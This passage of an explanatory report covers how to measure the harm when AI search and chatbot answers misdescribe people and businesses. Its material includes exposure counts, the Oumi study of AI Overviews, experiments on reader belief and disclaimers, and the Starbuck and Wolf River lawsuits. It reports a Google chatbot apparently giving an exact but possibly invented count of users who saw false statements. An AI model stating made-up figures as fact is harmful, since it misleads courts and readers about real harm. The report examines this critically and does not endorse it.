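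The EU AI Act is broader. It requires reports of serious incidents from providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, and from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which probably include the models behind the largest chatbots. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It covers four outcomes:

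- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A business would probably have to argue that its lost sales are serious harm to property, which seems a strained reading. A person has a better argument, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The complaint noyb filed on Holmen's behalf alleges that a false answer broke the GDPR's accuracy rule. If a regulator agreed, the answer might count as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the complaint is still pending, so this reading is untested. Even if a harm were reported, the public might not learn of it, because the Act does not require the authorities to publish or combine the reports.

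### Better records and the case for selective databases

Confidential reporting would help with cases that somebody already knows about. A firm could report a false accusation of fraud without repeating it in public, and a provider could pass on what it learns from feedback forms. Li and colleagues mention that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, was developing a confidential repository. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a mandatory confidential repository under federal oversight, with first-hand, validated reports. Companies disclose so little voluntarily that a legal duty to report would probably achieve more than a promise of confidentiality. Neither would produce a report from a firm that does not know why its customers left, and outsiders could not check confidential reports.

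Grouped entries would suit recurring errors. The AIID already groups separate incidents as *variants* when they involve the same system and similar causes and harms, but each variant still needs its own documented harm. A more useful entry would describe a fault, such as an AI search tool confusing publishers with similar names. It would list the confirmed subjects, the dates, the number of answers tested and the number that were false.

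Analysts would then have to count subjects rather than entries. In the self-harm example, 12 AIID entries for 2025 represented between 10,000 and 110,000 harms. Two entries that each described many cases accounted for nearly all of them.

Published rates are the best way to measure small, scattered losses, because nobody has to identify each lost customer. Mengesha and colleagues argue that harms too diffuse or private for individual reports require surveys and data from providers. They also recommend defining each rate by who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. For misdescriptions, one such rate would be the number of AI answers per year about licensed roofing firms in a given state that contain a damaging false claim. An audit could estimate the share of false answers, and the provider could supply the number of questions. A provider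 that measured its own error rate would have an incentive to define errors narrowly, so outside auditors would need to check a sample of the answers.

The existing databases don't need to accept every false answer. If even one in 1,000 AI answers about businesses contained an error, every 10 million answers would add 10,000 cases, about seven times the AIID's current total, and its editors could hardly check them all. If they published reports unchecked, a firm that had settled a fraud complaint could report an answer that correctly said so as an AI error. Publishing an entry about a false accusation also risks spreading the accusation.

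Atherton and McGregor want the threshold for an incident to be low enough to include short-lived damage to someone's reputation, but not so low that every software defect counts. That seems a reasonable balance for a collection of individual cases. Auditors can turn these cases into tests, as they can with complaints.

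## Estimating how many people saw a false answer

A complaint or an incident report shows that at least one person saw a false answer. To estimate the loss, an evaluator also needs to know the exposure, which is roughly the number of relevant questions people asked (*N*) times the share of answers that contained the false description (*p*). Outsiders can measure *p* by asking the questions themselves, but they have to infer *N* from indirect evidence. The provider can count both from its logs, if it still has them.

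The number of readers also matters in defamation cases. Claimants in England and Wales have to show serious harm, which is difficult if the only person who saw the statement did not believe it (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

### What an outsider can estimate

Search companies offer advertisers tools that estimate how often people search for a phrase each month. An evaluator can enter a roofing firm's name, then the name followed by each word that autocomplete suggests. The estimates are rough, especially for rare phrases, and they count searches, not people. If firms in three states share a name, the tool adds their searches together.

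The evaluator then runs each search many times and records whether an AI Overview appears and whether it contains the false claim. The table shows an invented example.

| Search | Searches per month | Share that show an Overview | Share of Overviews with the false claim | Exposures per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's name | 300 | 20% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Name + "reviews" | 100 | 60% | 10% | 6.0 |
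| Name + "complaints" | 20 | 80% | 50% | 8.0 |
| Total | 420 | | | 15.2 |

The search for complaints makes up less than 5% of the searches but more than half of the exposures. An evaluator who multiplied the 420 searches by the simple averages of the two percentages would get 46 exposures a month, three times the correct number.

This method misses every question that doesn't name the firm. A homeowner who searches for "reliable roofers near me" may get an answer that warns against the firm, but no keyword tool would connect that search with it. Exposure through chatbots is even harder to estimate, because people phrase their questions more freely, often over several messages, so there is no single phrase to count.

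Autocomplete is evidence that people make a search, but not of how many do. It can also lead more people to the false answer. In the Munich case, someone who began typing the publisher's name could pick the suggested word for "fraud scheme" and get the false Overview without having planned to look for a scandal.

Repeated searches measure only how often a false claim appears now, so a firm that discovers the error in June cannot use them to find out how often the claim appeared in March. Correlated answers also widen the margin of error, as they do in an audit.

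A *browsing panel* is a group of people who let researchers record what they see online. In principle it measures exposure directly, but it is far too small to detect most misdescriptions. If 5,000 of a country's 250 million adults saw a false answer about a firm, a random panel of 10,000 adults would have about an 18% chance of including any of them. If nobody on the panel saw it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or 75,000 adults nationwide. Panels are more useful for estimating general rates, such as how often searches for local firms show an Overview, which an evaluator can put into a calculation like the one above.

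### Counting exposures from the provider's logs

A provider can record each question, the full answer, the time, the account or device, and what was on the screen. Screen data matters because readers don't always see the full answer. When the AI start-up Oumi collected AI Overviews to study their accuracy, its software had to press a button to reveal the full text, so a reader who didn't press it would have missed any false claim in the hidden part.

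Suppose a chatbot has been telling people that a national moving company lost its licence. The provider first searches for answers about the company, including those that misspell its name or refer to it only as "they", and excludes answers about other companies with the same name. It finds 50,000 answers for the year.

Next, it looks for the false claim in any wording, such as "no longer authorised to operate" or "had its permit revoked". A language model flags 2,000 answers. People check 200 of these and find the claim in 160, or 80%, which suggests that about 1,600 of the flagged answers contain it. They also check 1,000 of the 48,000 unflagged answers and find the claim in five, which suggests another 240. The estimate is therefore 1,840 answers, with a 95% range of roughly 1,600 to 2,100. Most of the uncertainty comes from using only five cases to estimate how many answers the model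 missed. A provider that checked only flagged answers would report too low an estimate with too narrow a range.

The provider then has to estimate how many people read the answers, which requires a judgement at each step. Someone who asks on a phone and again on a laptop may look like two readers, while a couple who share an account look like one. The company's staff and lawyers will also have asked the question, and journalists and auditors may have too. The provider can make each judgement twice, once strictly and once generously.

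| Invented count | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the false claim | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| Claim was visible on the screen | 960 | 1,680 |
| After merging repeat readers | 770 | 1,510 |
| After removing test questions | 600 | 1,450 |

It would report between 600 and 1,450 readers. Outsiders need to see both columns because a provider that fears a lawsuit has an incentive to label real readers as testers, and the wording of a question seldom shows whether the person was a reader or a tester. The provider should also separate the readers from before and after the first news story about the error. Many of the later readers will have come because they had heard that the claim was false.

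### Privacy and deleted logs

To make this count, the provider has to search its users' conversations for a named person or company. It can search internally and release only the total, but even a total can reveal who asked. If a job applicant learns that exactly one person asked about them on the day after an interview, they can guess who it was. Rounding the totals and withholding any below ten, say, would prevent this, but it would also mean withholding the totals for many little-known subjects.

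Logs are also incomplete, because users delete conversations and providers clear out old records, partly to comply with privacy law. If 40% of the conversations from a certain month survive and 600 of them contain the false claim, the simple estimate is 600/0.4, or 1,500. This assumes that deletion is unrelated to subject matter. Someone who looked up a neighbour's criminal record may be more likely to delete the conversation than someone who asked when a shop closes, in which case the estimate for false claims about criminal records will be too low.

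Courts can stop the deletion. In 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. This preserved the evidence but reduced the privacy of users who had nothing to do with the dispute. A less intrusive option for misdescriptions is to start counting exposures when a complaint arrives and keep only the count. The count would miss exposures from before the complaint, so subjects have good reason to complain as soon as they learn of an error.

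### The Oumi study of AI Overviews

In April 2026 The New York Times published an estimate of wrong answers across all AI Overviews. At the newspaper's request, Oumi had run 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the Overviews were correct in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 produced them, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

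The newspaper applied an error rate of about one in ten to the more than five trillion searches that Google processes a year. The extract in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* gives the result as "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". TechSpot calculated 57 million an hour, or about 500 billion a year, while Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, calculated 225 billion a year. Nine per cent of five trillion is 450 billion, so Chandler's figure would be right if half of all searches showed an Overview.

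Ortiz notes in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that not every search shows an AI Overview, and nobody outside Google knows precisely what share do. Oumi's study can't provide that figure because its software waited a minute and tried again, several times, when a search returned no Overview. This is a sensible way to collect Overviews, but an evaluator measuring exposure needs to count the searches that return none. Oumi also left out Overviews if it couldn't find the exact passages they cited, so the 91% applies only to the rest.

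Google rejected the study. A spokesperson told Ortiz that it "uses one AI to grade another", relies on an old benchmark full of errors and does not reflect what people search for.

The benchmark's errors probably matter somewhat. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a checked version, which Google itself produced, are within about 3% of their scores on the original. But a difference of three percentage points would be a third of a 9% error rate.

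The AI grading is harder to assess. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the answers were correct, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited sources supported them. People checked a small sample of these judgements. Oumi gives the example of 25 accurate Overviews on which its own model made few mistakes, but that is little evidence for correcting thousands of ratings.

Google's best point is that the benchmark does not reflect real searches. OpenAI chose questions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o had got wrong, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary searches. But every question also had to have one indisputable answer that would not change. This excludes opening hours, prices and whether a firm still holds a licence, which are the facts a small business most needs an AI system to get right. The error rate for questions about such a business could be higher or lower than 9%. Maarten Sap of Carnegie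 Mellon University called Google's objection "somewhat valid", but told Ortiz that researchers can only test through the ordinary search page. Google has also released Gemini 3.5 since the study, so the 91% accuracy figure may be out of date.

### Why wrong answers are not harmed subjects

Even a perfect count of wrong answers would not show how many people and organisations were harmed, because some wrong answers damage nobody's reputation. In one of the newspaper's examples, an Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Another named the wrong river to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. An Overview that reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame did misdescribe a person, but he is unlikely to lose work because of it.

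The study also missed some false statements, because Oumi judged only whether an Overview answered the question correctly. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. If the question was about his age, the answer counted as correct. An Overview asked for a roofing firm's address could also count as correct if it gave the right address but added a fraud complaint that never happened.

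Oumi found that a third of the claims in the Overviews lacked support in the cited sources, though an unsupported claim can still be true. The share was 11% in the larger analysis of AI Overviews from May 2026. Oumi checked claims against the specific passages that Google's links pointed to, which may explain part of the difference.

To estimate the number of damaging misdescriptions from the number of searches, an evaluator would need at least four proportions that nobody has published. The proportions in this table are invented.

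| Step | Share | Left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | | 5 trillion |
| Show an Overview | 20% | 1 trillion |
| Overview contains an error | 3% | 30 billion |
| Error is about an identifiable person or organisation | 5% | 1.5 billion |
| Error could damage that person or organisation | 2% | 30 million |

The result, 30 million damaging answers, is 15,000 times smaller than 450 billion. It is also extremely uncertain. If each of the four shares could be three times higher or lower, the total could be anywhere from about 370,000 to 2.4 billion. The estimate counts answers rather than subjects, so 30 million could mean 30,000 subjects with 1,000 answers each, or 3 million subjects with ten each.

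### *Starbuck v. Google* and a number from a chatbot

Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google contains a remarkably precise figure for exposure: 2,843,917 users. It came from Google's own AI system.

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware ruling that let the suit go ahead, lists the 22 statements Starbuck is suing over, all from August to October 2025. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) attributes the false accusations to Bard, although Google had already merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024. To count how many people saw a statement, it matters which product generated it, because different products leave different records. Starbuck attributes many of the statements to Gemma, a family of Google models that people can also download and run on their own computers, where Google would have no log.

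The figure is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent a number just as it can invent a newspaper article, and nothing made public in the case shows that this one had access to Google's usage records. Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?*, an opinion piece critical of Google, quotes the answer as "approximately 2,843,917 unique users", which is odd because the number is exact to the last digit. The quoted answer gives no dates and does not identify which false statements those users received. Starbuck also relies on the chatbot for his allegation that Google deliberately engineered a bias against him.

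An evaluator can test a chatbot's figure for how many users received a false answer by asking for it in several new conversations, and by asking how many users received false statements about a person who does not exist. If the number changes between conversations, or the chatbot also gives a number for the invented person, it is probably making the figure up. Even a number that stays the same may not come from a log.

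Google pointed out that Starbuck accuses its AI of constantly producing falsehoods about him, yet asks the court to believe this one answer. According to Mind Matters, Google also asked in its motion "who was at the keyboard" and whether the user was simply testing the system. That is a fair question, because an exposure count should not include answers that only Starbuck and his lawyers saw. Google's first public response was less convincing. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a spokesperson who said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that Google had addressed in 2023, two years before the first of the 22 statements.

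On 24 July 2026, Adams rejected Google's request to dismiss the case. At this stage the court had to decide only whether the allegation could be true. Adams found it possible that Google's AI tracks its users, counted them correctly and gave the number without manipulation by Starbuck. Adams did not endorse the figure, and warned in a footnote that proving other people received the statements "may prove challenging".

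Apart from the chatbot's number, the only evidence so far is Starbuck's account that his children, colleagues and two strangers received false statements. His lawyer acknowledged that they would probably have to identify the two strangers and question them under oath.

The case can now move to discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Starbuck can ask for Google's logs, though the ruling does not mention them. Google could object that the request is too broad or would expose its users' conversations. A request for totals would be easier to defend. For each of the 22 statements, Google could report how many answers contained it, when those answers were given and how many accounts received them, excluding the accounts of Starbuck and his lawyers.

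The OECD monitor's entry on the case, written by an AI system, presents the unverified number as fact: the false statements "were shown to millions of users". An evaluator who took exposure figures from incident databases could use a chatbot's guess without knowing it.

### Transparency reports and access for researchers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a more general solution in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written when the EU AI Act was still a draft. They want AI companies to publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would report how it defines and detects the harm, how often users encountered it, and what the company did in response. For defamation, an AI model would pick out conversations about living people, and human reviewers would check them for damaging falsehoods.

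They argue that this is affordable because a company needs to analyse only a small sample of conversations. A small sample is enough for common harms but not for rare ones. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a damaging falsehood about a real person, a company has to sample 10 million conversations to find about 100 cases. If 2% of conversations are about living people, an automated filter that selects those would leave reviewers with 200,000. A second filter for damaging claims could reduce this to perhaps 10,000, but somebody would still have to check the facts in each, and both filters would miss some cases.

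For misdescriptions, the proposal has had little visible effect. The computer scientist David Bader told Ortiz that Google disputed Oumi's study without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own. But companies can publish figures on harmful conversations, as OpenAI did for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

If outside researchers had access to the data, there would be less need to trust a company's own count. Bader argues that companies deploying AI on this scale should pay for independent audits. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from very large search engines, including Google Search, to study systemic risks. A researcher could choose a random sample of firms, ask how many Overviews named each one, and combine those counts with an audit of answers about the same firms. Google might argue that errors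 about small firms are not a systemic risk.

A report covering all users would not show how many people saw a false claim about a particular firm. The provider could give the firm an estimate when it corrects the error, even if only a broad range such as "100 to 1,000 readers". The records used for the estimate would also let the provider send those readers a correction, much as a manufacturer notifies buyers when it recalls a product.

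## Measuring how a false answer changes what readers believe and do

Some readers who receive a false answer skip the false sentence, disbelieve it, or would have chosen another firm anyway. In the expected loss formula, *r* (belief) and *d* (the change in decisions) account for these readers. Logs don't show what a reader would have done without the false answer, so they can't be used to estimate *d*. Researchers can instead estimate *d* with an experiment, by showing similar people different answers and comparing their choices.

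### An experiment with a planted false claim

Suppose participants choose between two invented roofing firms. Everyone sees the firms' prices and a few reviews, and most also see a short text about the first firm. The researchers choose at random whether to keep this text accurate or add a false claim that the firm settled a fraud complaint. They also randomly label it as an AI answer or a web page extract, without changing the wording. This makes four groups, and a fifth sees no text. The table shows invented results.

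| Text about the first firm | Choose it after accurate text | Choose it after false claim | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an AI answer | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Labelled as a web page | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| No text | 48% | | |

The firm loses 20 percentage points when the false claim comes from AI and 25 when it comes from a web page, so the AI label makes the claim slightly less persuasive. The 20-point drop is the right estimate of the firm's loss, because the alternative to a false AI answer is an accurate one, not the same accusation on a web page. If the system would otherwise have given no answer, the right comparison is with the group that read no text, and the drop is 18 points.

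If the claim affects only the people who believe it, the 20 points equal *r* × *d*. If 60% of participants believe it, *d* is 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33. Because the formula uses only the product, researchers can ask about belief after participants choose, so the questions don't influence the choice by drawing attention to the claim. However, paid participants probably read the text more carefully than they would at home. If only half of real readers would reach the false sentence, the product falls to 10 points.

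Participants should also earn less if they choose a worse firm. Researchers can give each invented firm a fixed quality score and pay each participant a bonus that rises with the score of the firm they choose. The same design works for job applicants, with participants acting as recruiters.

With about 90 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point drop. Detecting the 5-point difference between the two labels would take about 2,800 people in each of four groups, because both drops being compared are uncertain. So small experiments can show that a false claim does damage, but not whether AI makes the damage worse.

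Invented firms are the safest subjects, as long as no real firm has the same name. With real firms, the researchers themselves spread a falsehood, so they should get each firm's consent, use only mild claims such as wrong opening hours, and pay for any business the firm loses. After participants make their choice, researchers should tell them exactly which sentence was false, give the correct fact, and ask them to repeat it in their own words. A follow-up a week later can show whether anyone still believes the claim. People who quit halfway need the correction too, so before the experiment starts, researchers should arrange a way to contact them.

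### What experiments have found

An early experiment shows that wrong AI answers can change what people choose. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. Some used ordinary search and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. For the last pair, the tool often gave the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the car look less roomy than it was. Only 47% of the people using the AI tool chose correctly for this pair, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

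Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked just one question about the last pair. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The other seven got a right answer and chose the right car. But participants' pay didn't depend on their choices, and they had a rule that made one figure decisive, whereas a homeowner also considers price, reviews and what the neighbours say. The experiment compared two whole tools, so it cannot separate the effect of the wrong figure from the effect of getting it from AI. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, but that affects how often people meet errors more than how they respond to them.

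*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary shopping. The researchers took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for four products and reversed the judgements, so that a camera's fast autofocus became slow. Then 278 people rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to buy each product for a friend. The estimates imply that a negative summary lowered this rating by about 1.35 points if people saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.56 points if they saw it after them. A positive summary raised the rating by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, perhaps partly because people already liked the products and their ratings had less room to rise. Roughly half of the ratings did not change when the AI summary appeared.

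*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages about debated health issues. Compared with no summary, an AI summary shifted people's attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. It shifted their intentions to act by 0.21 standard deviations when it described harms and by 0.09, which could be due to chance, when it described benefits. An evaluator who measured only attitudes might therefore overestimate the change in behaviour.

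These experiments are good evidence that false or slanted AI answers can influence readers, but they don't provide a value of *d* for a roofing firm or a job applicant, because they tested products and public issues rather than accusations against a firm or a named person. Two of them also measured ratings, and converting 1.35 points on a scale into lost sales would require observing real choices.

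### Prior knowledge, severity and stakes

Readers who know a firm well have a reason to doubt a false claim about it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, summaries about benefits were more persuasive to people who knew less about the issue, but familiarity did not clearly protect people against summaries about harms, which are more like an accusation. If readers' prior knowledge does protect firms, little-known firms are doubly disadvantaged, because AI systems make more errors about them and fewer readers can spot those errors.

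Wang and colleagues found that negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, but Xu and colleagues found no reliable difference between harms and benefits. Neither experiment compared mild accusations with serious ones. A serious accusation may be harder to believe but more likely to change what people do if they believe it, so *r* could fall and *d* could rise as severity increases. Researchers could test this by planting claims of different severity, from wrong opening hours to fraud.

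Higher stakes give readers a reason to check a claim, but also a reason to avoid the firm without checking. Suppose a homeowner would save $1,000 by hiring the accused roofer instead of a competitor, but would lose $20,000 if the roofer turned out to be a fraud. Hiring the accused roofer makes financial sense only if the chance of fraud is below 5%. A homeowner who thinks the accusation is probably false may still put that chance at 20% and hire someone else. The formula treats belief as yes or no, so counting only convinced readers would miss this lost job, while comparing the groups' choices would capture it.

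### How often readers check the sources

Readers seldom open the pages that an AI answer cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports, from a browsing panel, that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. Checking sources is more common in chatbots, but still unusual. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which ChatGPT had the highest rates. People hovered over about 22% of its references and clicked about 12%.

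These averages cover all kinds of questions. Somebody about to spend $20,000 on a roof may check more often than somebody who wants to know an actor's age. Still, readers who don't check have few other ways to tell whether an answer is right. In an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of wrong chatbot answers at 3.63 on average before they learned the truth, and correct answers at 3.78.

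Links can make readers trust an answer more even when the links don't support it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found in an experiment with 4,927 US adults that adding links to AI search results increased trust equally whether the links were valid or invalid. They also showed people identical text labelled as either AI or ordinary search, as in the roofing experiment, and people trusted it less on average when it was labelled as AI. The evidence for the labelling result is weaker, because it was the only main result whose statistical significance changed in one of their robustness checks.

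By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Both findings about sources can be true. Every reader sees that an answer has links, but only those who open a useful page can find the error. When 1% of visits lead to a click on a cited source, the links probably reassure far more readers than they help to find the error. In a conflation like MacIsaac's, clicking may make a reader more certain of the false claim.

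### Whether disclaimers make readers discount false claims

AI providers often warn that answers may contain mistakes. If readers heeded these warnings, *r* would be low and a false answer would do little damage. The warnings counted in OpenAI's favour in *Walters v. OpenAI*, but the reader in that case was unusually wary.

The best evidence for disclaimers comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They gave 400 people difficult logic questions and estimation tasks, followed by advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong. Below each piece of advice, one group saw a reminder to verify the information. On the logic questions, people with the reminder resisted wrong advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% without it, a difference on the border of statistical significance. On the estimation tasks, the reminder had a clear effect only under the strictest of three definitions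 of following the advice.

Even if the 12-point improvement is real, people given the reminder still followed wrong advice 44% of the time. They had also worked out their own answer first and could check the advice by reasoning. Most readers of AI answers about businesses don't have that advantage, because reasoning can't establish facts such as whether a roofer settled a fraud complaint in 2021.

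A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing what they do. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Labelling the chatbot only as AI had no detectable effect. A label warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong reduced trust in it, but people who saw this label were about as sure they were in the right, and about as willing to make amends, as those who saw no label. This is only indirect evidence, because flattery may be harder to discount than a factual error about somebody else. The researchers ask whether warnings about mistakes have the same weakness.

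*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that disclaimers can backfire, because some respondents took them as a sign of honesty. The evidence is weak because the survey had only 52 respondents, most of them highly educated, and its measure of influence is doubtful. When there was no disclaimer, respondents still rated the influence of "the disclaimer" at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.23 for one in small print.

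The basic problem with a general disclaimer is that it applies equally to true and false answers. A homeowner who takes it to mean that one answer in ten is wrong will still think a fraud accusation is 90% likely to be true. That is far above the 5% at which it makes sense to hire someone else.

Warnings about a particular claim seem to work better. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted in red the figures that the model had given a low probability. On the question that the model tended to get wrong, 53% to 58% of people who saw highlighting chose correctly, compared with 26% of those who didn't, because more of those who saw it asked again. But this highlighting misses false claims that the model gives a high probability. Highlighting can also make readers doubt true statements. Li and Aral found that it reduced trust even when it marked high-probability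 passages in green as well as marking low-probability ones.

A disclaimer may matter even less to the legal rights of the person an answer describes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* argues that readers who accept a disclaimer cannot give up that person's rights, and that a newspaper could not escape liability by warning that its accusation might be inaccurate. Liability under US libel law does depend partly on whether a reasonable reader would take a statement as fact, so an obvious parody is safe. But an evaluator estimating losses has no reason to leave out unreasonable readers, since a firm loses just as much when a gullible customer leaves as when a reasonable one does.

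### What people say they would do

Surveys are cheaper than experiments, but they record what people say rather than what they do. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) describes a survey, published by the BBC and run with the polling company Ipsos, that asked 2,000 people across the UK about errors in AI summaries of news. It found that 35% of UK adults "instinctively agree the news source should be held responsible" for such errors. On responsibility more generally, 36% said AI providers should ensure the quality of answers, 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules, and 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that all age groups held the cited source at least partly responsible.

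The BBC concluded that an error in an AI summary can reduce confidence in the outlet the summary names. That is plausible, but someone could hold a broadcaster responsible without trusting it less, or trust it less without watching it less. The gap between 35% and 23% also suggests that the result depends on the wording of the question.

The survey also differs from the expected loss formula because its respondents knew that the summary contained an error. Their answers therefore concern the damage to a news source after people discover an error. In the formula, *r* and *d* measure the damage to any subject while people still believe the error, and a broadcaster could suffer both kinds of damage.

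People are also poor judges of what influences them. Participants in the shopping experiment said customer reviews were more helpful than AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes changed their ratings more. Similarly, the *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, based on surveys in six countries, describes public trust in AI search answers as "moderate and conditional", yet people rarely open the sources.

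Researchers could turn the BBC's question into a measure of behaviour by showing people an AI summary that misquotes a broadcaster, then telling a random half of them about the error. Everyone would then choose articles to read from several outlets. If fewer people in the informed half chose the broadcaster's articles, the difference would measure how much discovering the error damages the broadcaster.

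### Whether a correction undoes the damage

When a provider corrects an answer, the next person who asks gets accurate information, but the correction may be too weak or too late for people who saw the false answer. The roofing experiment could test this by showing some participants a second answer before they choose. The invented results below use the same firm as before.

| What participants see | Choose the firm | Share of the damage repaired |
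|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer only | 50% | |
| False answer only | 30% | 0% |
| False answer, then an accurate one that doesn't mention the error | 38% | 40% |
| False answer, then a notice that it was wrong | 46% | 80% |

The closest evidence suggests that a silent correction would have little effect. Wang and colleagues found that customer reviews could overturn a first impression from an AI summary, but an AI summary could not overturn one from reviews. A positive summary that came second raised purchase intent by only about 0.2 points. A firm might therefore gain more from genuine customer reviews than from a corrected AI answer. However, the researchers did not test whether a second AI summary could correct an earlier one, and a reader may take a new answer from the same system more seriously.

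An explicit notice would probably work better. *When Should I Trust This?* found that an answer's correctness had little effect on people's ratings until they learned the truth, after which it mattered more than any other factor the study varied. But people were rating the answer, not a person or firm it described. A homeowner may accept that an accusation was false and still feel uneasy about the roofer.

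Most readers of a false answer will never get such a notice. Someone who has already hired another roofer has no reason to ask about the first one again. The provider may be unable to contact a person who searched without signing in, and it cannot identify people who heard the claim from a friend. Readers are also less likely to find the truth themselves, since people in the browsing panel ended their session on 26% of pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one.

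If a homeowner signs a contract with a competitor on Tuesday, even a perfect correction on Wednesday won't bring the job back. An evaluator should therefore reduce *r* × *d* only for readers who received a correction before they decided, and apply it in full to everyone else who saw the false answer.

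## Estimating the loss against what would have happened otherwise

Estimates of the counterfactual loss use both counts of readers and experiments on their decisions. Nobody can observe what a subject would have had without the misdescription, so an evaluator has to reconstruct it. The solar contractor Wolf River Electric has unusually good evidence that customers left because of a false answer, but that evidence covers only a small part of the loss the company claims.

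### The invented lawsuit against Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric became the largest solar contractor in Minnesota. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, its sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued it.

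Wolf River Electric sued Google for defamation in March 2025. According to the original complaint, *Summons* (2025), employees discovered a false claim about the company in an AI Overview around 2 September 2024. The overview, for the search "wolf river electric lawsuit", described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over misleading claims about savings, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. None of the four sources it cited supported this.

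| Cited source | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Star Tribune article | Hidden fees in solar loans. It mentions Wolf River, but not as a defendant |
| Angie's List review | A customer's complaint that Wolf River damaged a new roof |
| Attorney general's press release, April 2022 | A lawsuit against ten other parties |
| KROC News article | The same lawsuit, again without Wolf River |

The Overviews appear to conflate Wolf River with the solar companies that the attorney general did sue. As in the Munich case, the accusation varied with the search. One Overview listed Wolf River, which does not lend money, among solar lenders and mentioned court judgments that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. Another dated the lawsuit to March 2024. Some advised readers to contact the attorney general, and Wolf River says several customers did.

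Autocomplete led people towards these answers. When someone typed the company's name, Google suggested adding "lawsuit", "lawsuit update today" or "lawsuit minnesota settlement". According to a Google help page that the company attached, such suggestions reflect real searches, so other people had probably searched for a lawsuit.

Wolf River Electric (2025) added four of its officers as plaintiffs in an amended complaint because Overviews had contained accusations against them personally. Some of the screenshots came from searches that hardly any customer would make, such as one that combined the attorney general, the word "solar", the company's legal name and the name of its chief financial officer. Such screenshots add almost nothing to an estimate of how many people saw the accusation.

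Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports. No later ruling was public by early December 2026, so no court has decided whether Google is liable or how much Wolf River Electric lost. A Google spokesperson told The New York Times that "we acted quickly to fix it", but in November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced an answer about the nonexistent lawsuit.

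### Known customers and inferred losses

The complaint describes four customers who left or refused to sign, all in March 2025.

| Date | What the company lost | Price | Reason the customer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
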